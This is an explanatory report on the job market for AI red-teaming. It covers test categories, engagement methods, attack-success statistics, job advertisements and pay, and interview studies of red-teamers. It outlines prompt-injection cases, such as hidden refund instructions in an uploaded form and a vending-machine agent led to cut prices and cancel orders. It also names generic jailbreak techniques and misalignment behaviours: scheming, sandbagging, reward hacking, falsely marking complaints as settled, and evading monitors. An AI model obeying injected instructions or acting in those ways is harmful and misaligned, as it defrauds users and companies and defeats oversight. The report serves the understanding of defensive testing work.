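# The job market for AI red-teaming and jailbreak skills in trust and safety and security

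## What AI red-teamers do and what they test for

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. Red-teamers write inputs that might make a model misbehave, record what happens, and tell the system's owner what went wrong. Some work in trust and safety, the company function that writes and enforces rules against abuse of a product. Others work in computer security or for outside firms that sell testing. The name covers several different jobs, and an employer hiring for one may not need the others.

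### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The modern name comes from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

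From the 1970s, US agencies and companies sponsored "tiger teams" that broke into computer systems to find security holes, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the attacker in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks. Meanwhile, penetration testing, an authorized simulated attack on a computer system, became an ordinary commercial service. It involves an agreed scope, a written report and a retest, a routine that AI red-teaming has largely adopted.

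Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and inputs that fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work expanded after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to include hate speech, self-harm and other harmful content. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that the categories red-teamers worry about closely match those of content moderation. People from both security and content moderation therefore had relevant experience from the start.

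Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has mostly lost the military practice of questioning the plan itself. Most AI red teams attack a model that someone has already built.

### Four things to test for

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service agent on its website, running on a model from a large AI developer. The agent can read a customer's account, open documents that customers upload, freeze a card, and refund fees of up to $50. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) also uses a banking chatbot as its example, and sorts the chatbot's answers into two classes, benign and jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help or content its safeguards should refuse. Two classes are too few for the bank, which has four separate things to worry about.

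| Target | Adversary | What counts as a failure | Who bears the loss | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content misuse | A user, though innocent users can also set it off | Prohibited content, such as hate, sexual abuse material or self-harm advice | The user, the people the content attacks, the company's reputation | The developer through training; the deploying company through filters and instructions |
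| Dangerous-capability misuse | A user who wants to do serious harm | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly strangers | Mainly the developer |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who plants instructions in material the system reads | The system acts on those instructions | The user or the deploying company | Both, and the deploying company can do a lot |
| Misalignment | The model itself | It deceives, exceeds its authority or resists control when no user has asked it to | The deploying company in small cases, the public in large ones | Mainly the developer; the deploying company can limit permissions and keep watch |

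To test for content misuse, one tester poses as a customer who wants racist abuse on the bank's letterhead. Another poses as a customer in debt who mentions suicide but isn't trying to attack the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it. Microsoft's team tests for both.

To test for dangerous-capability misuse, the tester uses the bank's agent to ask the underlying model for help with malware, or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The bank can tell its agent to discuss only banking, but it has little control over what the model knows. If the help works, most of the victims will have no connection to the bank. How much of this testing makes sense depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may know too little about CBRN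 weapons to need it.

Prompt injection puts the bank's own money at risk. A fraudster could upload a dispute form with hidden instructions to issue a refund, and the agent may follow them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a similar live test, in which OpenAI aimed an automated attacker at an AI-run vending machine in its office. The machine's agent cut the price of one item to $0.50 and canceled another customer's order. Much of the protection can come from safeguards outside the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 test scenarios once the product also scanned incoming data and blocked dangerous actions.

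To test for misalignment, testers give the agent an ordinary workload with some pressure in it, such as a target for closing complaints, without planting an injection. Then they check whether it marks unresolved complaints as settled, refunds more than its limit, or carries on after a supervisor has told it to stop. Plain mistakes are hard to rule out. An agent that quotes the wrong balance may have misread the account, so testers need evidence that it had the correct figure before they call the error deception. A bad refund could come from an injection, misalignment or a bug, and the tester has to go through the logs to find out which.

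Not all companies divide the work this way. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treats child safety, agentic safety and alignment separately. Its later card for Mythos 5.1 puts malicious use of coding agents and prompt injection together under "agentic safety". It is therefore hard to tell from the word "safety" in a job title or contract what a red-teamer will test.

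The last two columns of the table suggest why some of this work might be easier to sell. With prompt injection, the company that loses the money can also buy the test and act on the findings. With dangerous capabilities, the loss falls on strangers, so demand has to come from developers' own policies, the law or fear of scandal. With misalignment, the bank has a strong reason to care about false complaint records but much less reason to pay for research into models that escape human control. This is a guess based on incentives, and the contracts and grants may not support it.

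### One engagement, from scope to retest

The bank and its testers first agree on which system to test, on which accounts, for how long, and what is off limits. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes first settling what artifact is under test, what threat model applies, what vulnerability the testers are looking for and what counts as success. The choice of artifact affects which flaws testers can find. In one Microsoft operation, the flaw was an outdated video-processing component, which prompting the model would not have exposed. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backward, which for the bank means starting from a wrongful refund, a leaked account or a mishandled conversation with a suicidal customer. Ranking these harms takes policy judgment, which trust-and-safety teams employ people to provide.

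The next step is the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and how many tries the attacker gets. Security teams write these routinely. The assumptions can make a system look safe or unsafe. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models on a platform run by Gray Swan AI, a testing company. Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger, but the agent got only one turn to respond. Real attackers usually know less, so the organizers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bank's fraudster would know less than the contestants did but could try again every day.

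Testers then attack the system through adversarial prompting, the skill people usually mean by red-teaming. The main techniques are publicly known: role-play, ambiguity, rewording a refused request, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and gradual escalation. In Microsoft's experience, these basic techniques often work as well as mathematical attacks that need access to a model's internals, and sometimes better. Penetration testers who have talked their way past a help desk have similar skills, as do trust-and-safety investigators who study how abusers evade rules, but neither profession traditionally practiced on language models. Testers also use scripts to run each idea in hundreds of variations. Many security workers can do this, and Microsoft offers a free tool for it, PyRIT. Automated attackers now do some of the prompting too.

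Someone has to judge which attempts worked. This is easy when the goal is an action such as a refund, because the judge can check whether the money moved. Dziemian and colleagues had a program check for the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a second judge also scored whether the agent's final message hid the attack from the user. Judging whether text breaks a rule is much harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread ten test prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. The choice of judge can also greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a 100% success rate when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50%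 when a language model graded the answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for a judge's mistakes:

measured rate = (share of real failures the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

If the bank's agent actually fails 3% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 7.5%. Most of the reported "failures" would be false alarms. Policy judgment also helps here, as does subject knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model graders can assess hate speech but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, so the team called in experts for those subjects. Security departments have cybersecurity experts, but few companies in either field have a toxicologist on staff.

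The testers then try to reproduce what they found. An exploit for conventional software usually works every time, but a language model may refuse a request it previously complied with. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had originally beaten, although at least half worked again in the Claude and GPT families. This step therefore requires statistics, which analysts who estimate how much abuse is on a platform are trained in but penetration testers have seldom needed.

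Testers report how to reproduce each failure, how serious it is and what might fix it. Microsoft's red team only finds problems and its product teams fix them, so a finding is useless if the product team can't understand it. Trust and safety and security both employ people who write such reports for a living.

After a fix, Majumdar and colleagues want testers to confirm that it works and has not broken something else; without that retest, they argue, red-teaming is just a performance. The retest should include new attacks as well as the old ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, but red-teamers who designed new attacks for that model reached 81%. The retest also needs a large enough sample;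 to claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is now below 1%, the bank would need about 300 clean attempts in a row, assuming the attempts are independent.

No single profession covers all of these skills. OpenAI sought help from more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Gillespie and colleagues note that they came mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity. Neither background is a close fit for misalignment testing, because creating a situation in which a model could misbehave without being prompted to is more like designing a psychology experiment.

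### Why three percent can be a lot

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the prohibited result. In the Gray Swan contest, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

Three percent sounds tolerable until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

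1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, it is still 22%. The fraudster needs only one refund to go through, and uploading a form costs nothing.

Researchers cause confusion by using the same name for a different quantity, the share of *goals* an attacker achieves at least once in some number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much repeated tries can inflate the result. They sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, with its randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. A client can learn very little from a consultant's success rate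 without knowing the number of tries.

But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong over many tries. The table compares its predictions with measurements from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, and CAISI's hijacking tests.

| Test | One try | After repeated tries | Formula predicts |
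|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |

One likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Imagine that a tenth of the bank's test cases succeed 30% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 3%, but 50 tries will break that tenth and nothing else, which gives 10% and not 78%. Unequal difficulty always pulls the true figure below the formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters,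 α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the success rate is then roughly

1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so persistence pays off slowly. With an average of 3% and α at 0.3, their exact formula gives about 43% after 50 tries. From 100 tries per request they could predict the success rate at 1,000 tries to within 1.7 percentage points on average, against 12 for a simpler baseline.

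A skilled attacker can do better by reading a refusal and changing approach. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on tests of 15 models. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation instead of sending single prompts, the attack success rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Adapting doesn't always help, since Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversations better than single prompts. Some repeated attempts also barely count as separate. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run that tried each request 100 times with identical text, against a model set to answer the same way each time. It suggests checking for this by counting the different responses.

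### How the skill reaches the market

The most visible route into red-teaming is a salaried job. Large technology companies have dedicated red teams, and Gillespie and colleagues also find people doing the work in trust-and-safety, responsible-AI and legal departments. Contract work varies much more. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts and crowd workers alongside employees and volunteers, so a contractor can be a specialist a lab consults about one hazard or one of the several hundred untrained people Anthropic once asked to make a chatbot behave badly.

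Some red-teamers start companies. Gillespie and colleagues name HiddenLayer, Mindgard, Noma and Protect AI among the boutique firms in this market, and expect their customers to include smaller AI companies that cannot afford their own red team. Other red-teamers earn money from bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws within a stated scope. Prize contests like Gray Swan's work similarly but run for a limited time.

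The fifth route is selling attack data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets of prompts and conversations that developers use to test models and improve their safety training. In the Gray Swan contest, the participating AI companies received all the attack data on their own models, which was presumably a good part of what they were paying for. The value of such data depends more on the variety of attacks than on their number. The organizers found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and for four of the five, every example came from a single contestant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger dataset may just repeat one attack.

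## What job advertisements ask for and offer

The red-teaming job advertisements in the table below, mostly from 2026, offer pay ranging from $24 an hour to $850,000 a year. Much of that difference depends on the employer and whether the job involves research, and less on which kind of failure the red-teamer looks for.

### Who is hiring, and to test what

Trust-and-safety departments mainly want people to test for content misuse. TikTok has an AI Content Red Team in its trust-and-safety department and advertised for someone to lead it worldwide. The team's *AI Content Red Team Analyst* looks for jailbreaks and other ways around the content rules and writes up the results. TikTok warns applicants for both jobs that they may see harmful material every day, including hate speech and depictions of self-harm.

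AI developers hire for a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) role involves attacking the company's own products with jailbreaks and prompt injections, and attempting payment fraud and account manipulation. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* role for cyber involves testing how much real attackers could gain from the company's models and whether the safeguards hold up against skilled users. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role involves leading similar work on biological and chemical risks and managing the company's biology bounty program.

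Anthropic also has a research group called the Frontier Red Team. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* measures how well models carry out cyberattacks and builds AI tools for defense. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* builds autonomous agents, and other agents to stop them. Anthropic describes the threat in the autonomy job as self-improving systems that "may be used adversarially", which falls somewhere between misuse and misalignment.

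Three researcher jobs at OpenAI are about misalignment. The *Researcher, Misalignment Research* builds demonstrations of how a model could deceive people or seek power, and turns them into repeatable tests. The *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* studies incidents in which agents did harm and trains models to avoid repeating them. The *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* prepares for a time when AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

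The other employers sell testing or supply the people who do it. Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* designs attack scenarios for the firm's public contests and tests systems for clients. 10a Labs, which does red-teaming and threat intelligence for AI companies, advertised for a general red-teamer and an *AI Red Teamer, Cyber*. Trajectory Labs, a security startup, sought someone to run its prompt-injection testing, in a job listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board as *Head of Evaluations, AI Red Teaming*. It has also hired by the hour, through an advertisement for an *AI Red Teamer (Contract)*. Scale AI, which produces training data for AI developers, advertised for an *Area Manager, Red Team* to supervise testers and a *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team* to deal with clients. OpenTrain AI and Handshake recruit people for AI training projects. OpenTrain AI advertised for an *AI Safety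 Red Team Expert* (2026), and Handshake for an *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)*.

| Job | Employer type | Target | Main skills wanted | Terms | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, global lead | Social platform | Content misuse | 5 years in trust and safety, security or similar; 5 years leading | Staff, San Jose | $159,000–384,000 |
| TikTok, analyst | Social platform | Content misuse | 3 years in the same fields; jailbreak or prompt testing | Staff, San Jose | $108,800–288,000 |
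| Scale AI, area manager | Data company | Mixed, with much harmful content | 2 years in red-teaming, trust and safety or similar; 1 year managing | Staff, on site in Texas | $98,000–122,000 |
| Scale AI, client lead | Data company | Misuse and prompt injection | Managing technical clients; knowledge of model behavior | Staff, San Francisco or New York | $121,600–190,000 |
| 10a Labs, general | Testing firm | General | Content moderation, disinformation or threat intelligence a plus | Staff, remote in US | $70,000–90,000 |
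| 10a Labs, cyber | Testing firm | Security of AI systems | Cybersecurity; certificates a plus | Staff, Washington, DC | $100,000–120,000 |
| Gray Swan, engineer | Testing firm | Prompt injection and agents | 1 year in AI red-teaming or similar; report writing | Staff, remote | $110,000–185,000 |
| Trajectory Labs, head of evaluations | Testing firm | Prompt injection | Designing and checking tests; building tools | Staff, Berkeley | $200,000–400,000 |
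| Trajectory Labs, red-teamer | Testing firm | An unreleased AI product | Proven ability to break or secure AI systems | Contract, remote | $50–80 an hour |
| Anthropic, safeguards | AI developer | Product abuse, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Penetration testing, jailbreaking, automation, public work | Staff, remote-friendly | $320,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber | AI developer | Dangerous capabilities; some prompt injection | Depth in security or model evaluation; coding | Staff, 3 office days a week | $198,000–320,000 |
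| OpenAI, biosafety | AI developer | Dangerous capabilities | 8 years of technical CBRN work | Staff, offices or remote | $158,400–320,000 |
| Anthropic, frontier cyber | AI developer | Dangerous capabilities | Security expertise; research on AI agents | Staff, San Francisco | $320,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic, frontier autonomy | AI developer | Autonomous systems | Software engineering; building AI agents | Staff, San Francisco | $320,000–850,000 |
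| OpenAI, misalignment | AI developer | Misalignment | 4 years in red-teaming, security or similar; research record | Staff, San Francisco | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, agent safety | AI developer | Misalignment | Machine-learning or research engineering | Staff, 3 office days a week | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | AI developer | Misalignment | Technical skill; judgment about research | Staff, San Francisco or London | $380,000–500,000 |
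| OpenTrain AI, four languages | Labor marketplace | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias | AI red-teaming experience; English and a second language | Contract, remote | $24–62 an hour |
| Handshake, generalist | Labor marketplace | Content misuse, dangerous capabilities, prompt injection | Writing adversarial prompts | Apparently hourly | $32–95 |

### Why the pay varies so much

The salaries in the table are base pay. OpenAI also offers equity with all five of its jobs but doesn't state how much, so total pay for those jobs is higher than the table shows.

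Pay depends most on the employer. A red-teamer with cybersecurity skills could earn $100,000–120,000 at 10a Labs, $198,000–320,000 at OpenAI, or $320,000–850,000 in Anthropic's research group. The jobs differ in difficulty, and Anthropic's range probably covers several levels of seniority, but the only overlap between the three ranges is at $320,000, the top of OpenAI's and the bottom of Anthropic's.

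Pay also varies by subject within a company. 10a Labs pays its cyber red-teamer $30,000 more than its generalist, a role for which it counts content moderation as useful experience. At OpenAI, the pay range for self-improvement safety starts $60,000 above the top of the range for cyber red-teaming, so misalignment skills seem to earn a large premium.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem instead to be paying for people who can run experiments on the most advanced models, whatever the subject. OpenAI offers the same $380,000–500,000 for agent safety and tells applicants they don't need previous work in safety or alignment. Anthropic offers its cyber and autonomy researchers identical salary ranges. A fairer test would be the salary for another job OpenAI has advertised, Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks, which deals with misuse and is in the same department as the self-improvement role.

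Rare expertise doesn't always bring higher pay either. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience for the biosafety job and sets no minimum number of years for the cyber job, yet the biosafety salary range starts almost $40,000 lower. This may be because the biosafety job is open to remote workers outside expensive cities.

Top advertised pay rose during 2026 for both misuse and misalignment work. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* gave the range for the self-improvement role as $295,000–445,000. By October OpenAI was offering $380,000–500,000, a 19% rise at the midpoint. Anthropic advertised its safeguards job at $300,000–320,000 in March and $320,000–405,000 in July, a 17% rise at the midpoint. Either company may have raised its range to hire more senior people, so it may not be paying more for the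 same person.

### Red-teaming by the hour

On July 30, 2026, OpenTrain AI posted four contract jobs with nearly the same duties but different language requirements. Native speakers of Danish or Dutch could earn $48–62 an hour, Portuguese speakers $29–45 and Thai speakers $24–35. OpenTrain classed the Thai job as expert-level and the better-paid Portuguese one as intermediate. All four were apparently open to residents of the same 30 countries, so local living costs do not explain the pay gap. The gap may come from the number of available speakers or from what each client would pay.

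The Portuguese rate works out at $58,000–90,000 for 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year. That is close to the salary of the 10a Labs generalist, who also gets health insurance, paid leave and a retirement plan. But the Portuguese job is part-time, and 20 hours a week for 50 weeks would pay $29,000–45,000.

Contractors may also have to test for many kinds of harm. Handshake wants one generalist to cover content safety, CBRN, cyberattacks, influence operations, child safety, self-harm and users' excessive attachment to a chatbot. An employer could use the term "CBRN red-teamer" for both this generalist and OpenAI's biosafety specialist, but only the specialist is likely to know whether a detailed answer would work.

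### Scale AI's center in Texas

Scale AI has a large group of red-teamers at an office in Southlake, in the Dallas area. In 2025, the company advertised for a *Dallas Site Lead* to take over a center with more than 70 workers, and it expected that number to roughly double within a year. The successful applicant would eventually oversee 100 to 300 or more employees and contractors, most of them on site.

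Scale calls its testers contributors and groups their work into campaigns. Each area manager oversees about 30–45 contributors, including two to four campaign leads, and assigns them to projects based on their skills and availability. The manager also trains newcomers, holds weekly feedback meetings, advises on content policy and starts formal procedures when someone performs badly. The manager handles timecards, leave and benefits with HireArt, a staffing firm that is the workers' employer of record, meaning their legal employer.

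The center is organized and hires much like a content-moderation operation. Scale AI requires two years of experience for an area manager, counts trust-and-safety or content-safety work toward it, and prefers people who have managed workers in settings such as content moderation, outsourcing or government services. It doesn't ask for programming, but it requires the ability to work with graphic material, some of which may be sexual or violent. Of the jobs in the table, this is probably the most direct way into red-teaming for a moderation team leader. A surviving job-board copy of Scale AI's *Area Manager, Red Team* lists a salary of $98,000–122,000. Scale doesn't give the contributors' pay in either advertisement.

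The work is mostly about misuse. In its advertisement for the client-facing job, Scale AI says it tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, misuse of agents, cybersecurity, CBRN, political bias and self-harm. It does not mention misalignment, although its clients include the leading AI developers that would have the most reason to test for it. Scale may still do some misalignment testing, since a job advertisement does not necessarily list every service.

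### Which skills recur

Almost every employer wants clear writing. OpenAI expects its cyber specialist to explain risks and limitations to people without the same background. OpenTrain AI wants even its hourly contractors to write reports that others can reproduce. Many employers also want good judgment about severity. OpenAI's cyber specialist must distinguish technical policy breaches from help that would make a real attacker more capable, given what the attacker could already get elsewhere.

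TikTok, Anthropic and OpenTrain require experience with jailbreaks or prompt injection. Such experience comes closest to being enough by itself in contract work. A contract advertisement from Trajectory Labs in late 2025 listed successful jailbreaks of leading models as highly valued. A later one, *AI Red Teamer*, listed them as essential, along with basic Python and command-line skills. Neither advertisement lists a degree as essential.

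The best-paid misuse jobs require more technical skill. Anthropic's safeguards engineer needs experience in penetration testing or a similar field, skill with web-security tools, and the ability to write automated tests. For its cyber job, OpenAI accepts either a security expert who can tell whether an attack is feasible or an evaluation specialist who can turn a vague question about risk into a repeatable test. Both must be able to code and know enough about the other's field to work with it.

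Several employers also value proof that a person can find flaws. Anthropic asks for public work such as blog posts, disclosed bug-bounty reports or CVEs (entries in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities). Gray Swan favors people who have competed in its contests and says it cares more about ability than credentials. Prize contests and bounties can therefore help someone get a job even when they pay little. By contrast, 10a Labs prefers cyber applicants with standard security certificates.

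A trust-and-safety background meets the minimum qualifications at TikTok and Scale, but not at Anthropic. Anthropic's safeguards job is in the "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" department, but its minimum qualifications are in computer security, and trust-and-safety experience is only preferred. The company's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, who develops ways to detect misuse of Claude models, can have a background in trust and safety or fraud detection, but the same skills list includes designing evaluations and turning research prototypes into working systems. A policy specialist without technical skills would struggle to get either job.

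### What only the misalignment jobs ask for

The self-improvement role at OpenAI includes several tasks that none of the misuse jobs do. One is to train "model organisms", which are models made to misbehave so that researchers can study the behavior. Another is to test methods for catching scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals; sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities; and reward hacking, in which it earns a good score without doing the intended task. The researcher might also prepare for losing access to models' written reasoning, which monitors now read for warning signs, or work on technical ways to verify that countries or companies are keeping to an AI safety agreement.

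Red-teaming is only a small part of this job. OpenAI mentions it once among the role's focus areas, where it means attacking the company's own measurements of misbehavior. For example, a researcher might test whether a scheming model could get past a monitor. Few of the techniques for getting a chatbot to break its content rules would help much with this work.

The feedback is different too. A jailbreaker usually knows within seconds whether an attack worked, while OpenAI wants its self-improvement researcher to anticipate problems that may not exist yet and to choose good projects with little feedback on whether the choice was right. Employers usually look for evidence of that judgment in a person's earlier research, and a self-taught jailbreaker will find it harder to show than a list of successful attacks.

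Some red-teaming skills carry over to misalignment research. OpenAI accepts four years of experience in AI red-teaming, security research or adversarial machine learning for its misalignment researcher role, and treats a graduate degree as optional. The work includes attacking safeguards and building automated red-teaming tools. But applicants also need a strong research record and must be comfortable with large machine-learning codebases. A security researcher who publishes could plausibly make the move, but a content red-teamer who doesn't program would have to retrain.

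### Pay per job and number of jobs

The salary for the self-improvement safety job shows that OpenAI is willing to pay a lot for one suitable person, but not how many such people it or other employers want. The salary may be high because few people can do the work, or because those who can would otherwise earn as much building AI models.

Suppose the 70 workers at Scale's Texas center in 2025 each worked 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, an invented figure within the range that OpenTrain offers. Their wages would total $4.2 million a year. Ten researchers paid the midpoint of OpenAI's self-improvement salary range would cost $4.4 million. Measured by total wages, demand for the two groups would be about equal, but there would be seven times as many jobs in Texas. Someone looking for work would care more about the number of openings, while a funder deciding which skills are scarce might care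 more about the salary.

Misalignment research jobs can outnumber jobs labeled as red-teaming, as they did at OpenAI in September 2026. Of the 818 open jobs on its careers page, only one, the cyber specialist, had "red team" in its title. Its Safety Systems and Alignment departments had 13 openings for researchers, and judging by the titles alone, about eight of them concerned misalignment, oversight or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Few of those eight are likely to consist mainly of attacking models, though, and much of the labor for misuse testing comes from outside firms like Scale, whose jobs would not appear on a developer's careers page.

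A few employers advertise red-teaming for misalignment by name. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Red Teamer* page lists two research jobs in London, one on a "Control Red Team" and one on a "Misuse Red Team". Control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. The page also lists two control jobs and an AI red-team engineer at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The board serves people who want to work on AI safety, and content-testing jobs like OpenTrain's would be easy to miss there, so counting only its openings might make demand for control and misuse work look about equal.

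### Why counting advertisements can mislead

The number of advertisements can differ from the number of people hired, because a company may cancel a job, hire several people from one advertisement or leave the page up to collect applications. OpenAI's biosafety and misalignment jobs each have their own page, but neither was on the company's list of openings in September 2026. They may have closed by then or opened later. Some jobs may also not appear in a company's own advertisements. Scale used one advertisement to find a manager for 30–45 testers, but a staffing firm may recruit the testers separately.

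Duplicate advertisements inflate counts of job openings. The cyber job at 10a Labs appears on the firm's own page, on the job board Startup.jobs and as the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Red Teamer, Cyber*. The firm lists it in Washington, DC, while the Opportunities Board calls it remote, so software that matches jobs by place might count it twice. OpenAI also probably renamed one job, which a search by title would find as two. In March 2026, its *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026) offered $295,000–445,000, the same range that IBTimes UK later gave for the self-improvement role, and a copy of the advertisement has almost the same text as the self-improvement one.

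Job titles can also be unreliable in other ways. In 2025 the job site The Muse advertised for a TikTok "Red Team Analyst" with five years' experience of auditing business processes. That analyst tests the company's enforcement systems, which is a different job from that of the analyst who tests its AI models. A search for "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among OpenAI's jobs would find both the safety researcher and a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*. The engineer works on making AI better at AI research, and the safety researcher is supposed to make that process safe.

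The jobs in the table are not a random sample. They lean heavily toward AI developers and their suppliers in the United States, and include no banks, hospitals or ordinary software companies that might need someone to test a chatbot they have bought. The table also leaves out employers that don't publish pay. Some details are less certain than others; for example, the Opportunities Board's description of the Trajectory Labs job is an AI-written summary.

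Job boards also fill in missing salaries with estimates. For example, isecjobs gave $160,000–237,000 in its listing for TikTok's *Global Lead, AI Content Red Team*, although TikTok's own range goes up to $384,000. Average salaries on such sites can be even less reliable, because they may combine AI red-teamers with penetration testers and other security staff who never work on a model. A single well-paid job is no better as a guide to the whole field. *O que faz um red teamer de IA?*, an October 2026 article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, quoted Anthropic's range of $320,000–405,000 but warned that this was not what the average red-teamer earns.

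## What interviews with red-teamers show

Applicants can't learn from a job advertisement whether anyone will act on a red-teamer's findings, or who looks at the worst material. Two groups of researchers asked people who do the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, most of whom test AI products for companies or government projects. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who build red-teaming datasets or reuse them in research.

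### Who the researchers talked to

Ren and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience, and none had more than four. Only two were women. The group included in-house red-teamers, engineers who red-team alongside their main job, two testers at outsourcing firms and five university researchers. The products they worked on ranged from shopping and fashion apps to tools for education and psychological therapy.

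Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public sites where researchers share datasets and papers, listed 107 suitable people and invited 76 of them. Fifteen of the 22 who accepted were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science. Three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk.

Interviews like these can show, for example, how a manager gets an unwelcome finding dropped and what that is like for the tester, but not how common it is. Some participants may share an employer, since two of those in China gave the same role, team size and specialty. Neither study reports pay, or how many people move into red-teaming from content moderation or security.

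Neither study describes anyone testing for misalignment, but this isn't evidence of how much demand there is for such testers, because the researchers weren't looking for them. Ren and colleagues excluded anyone whose work did not involve harm to users, including two people who tested AI for textile factories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for work on ordinary language tasks.

### Small teams and late findings

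Of the 13 participants in China who gave a team size, 11 worked in teams of 15 people or fewer. The "blue team", which defends the system and fixes its flaws, was usually larger. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Red teams also tend to start late. Eleven participants said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Serious flaws are expensive to fix by then. If testers discover a week before launch that a bank's agent reaches every customer's account through one shared login, the agent needs a redesign, which gives the product manager a strong reason to hope the testers are wrong.

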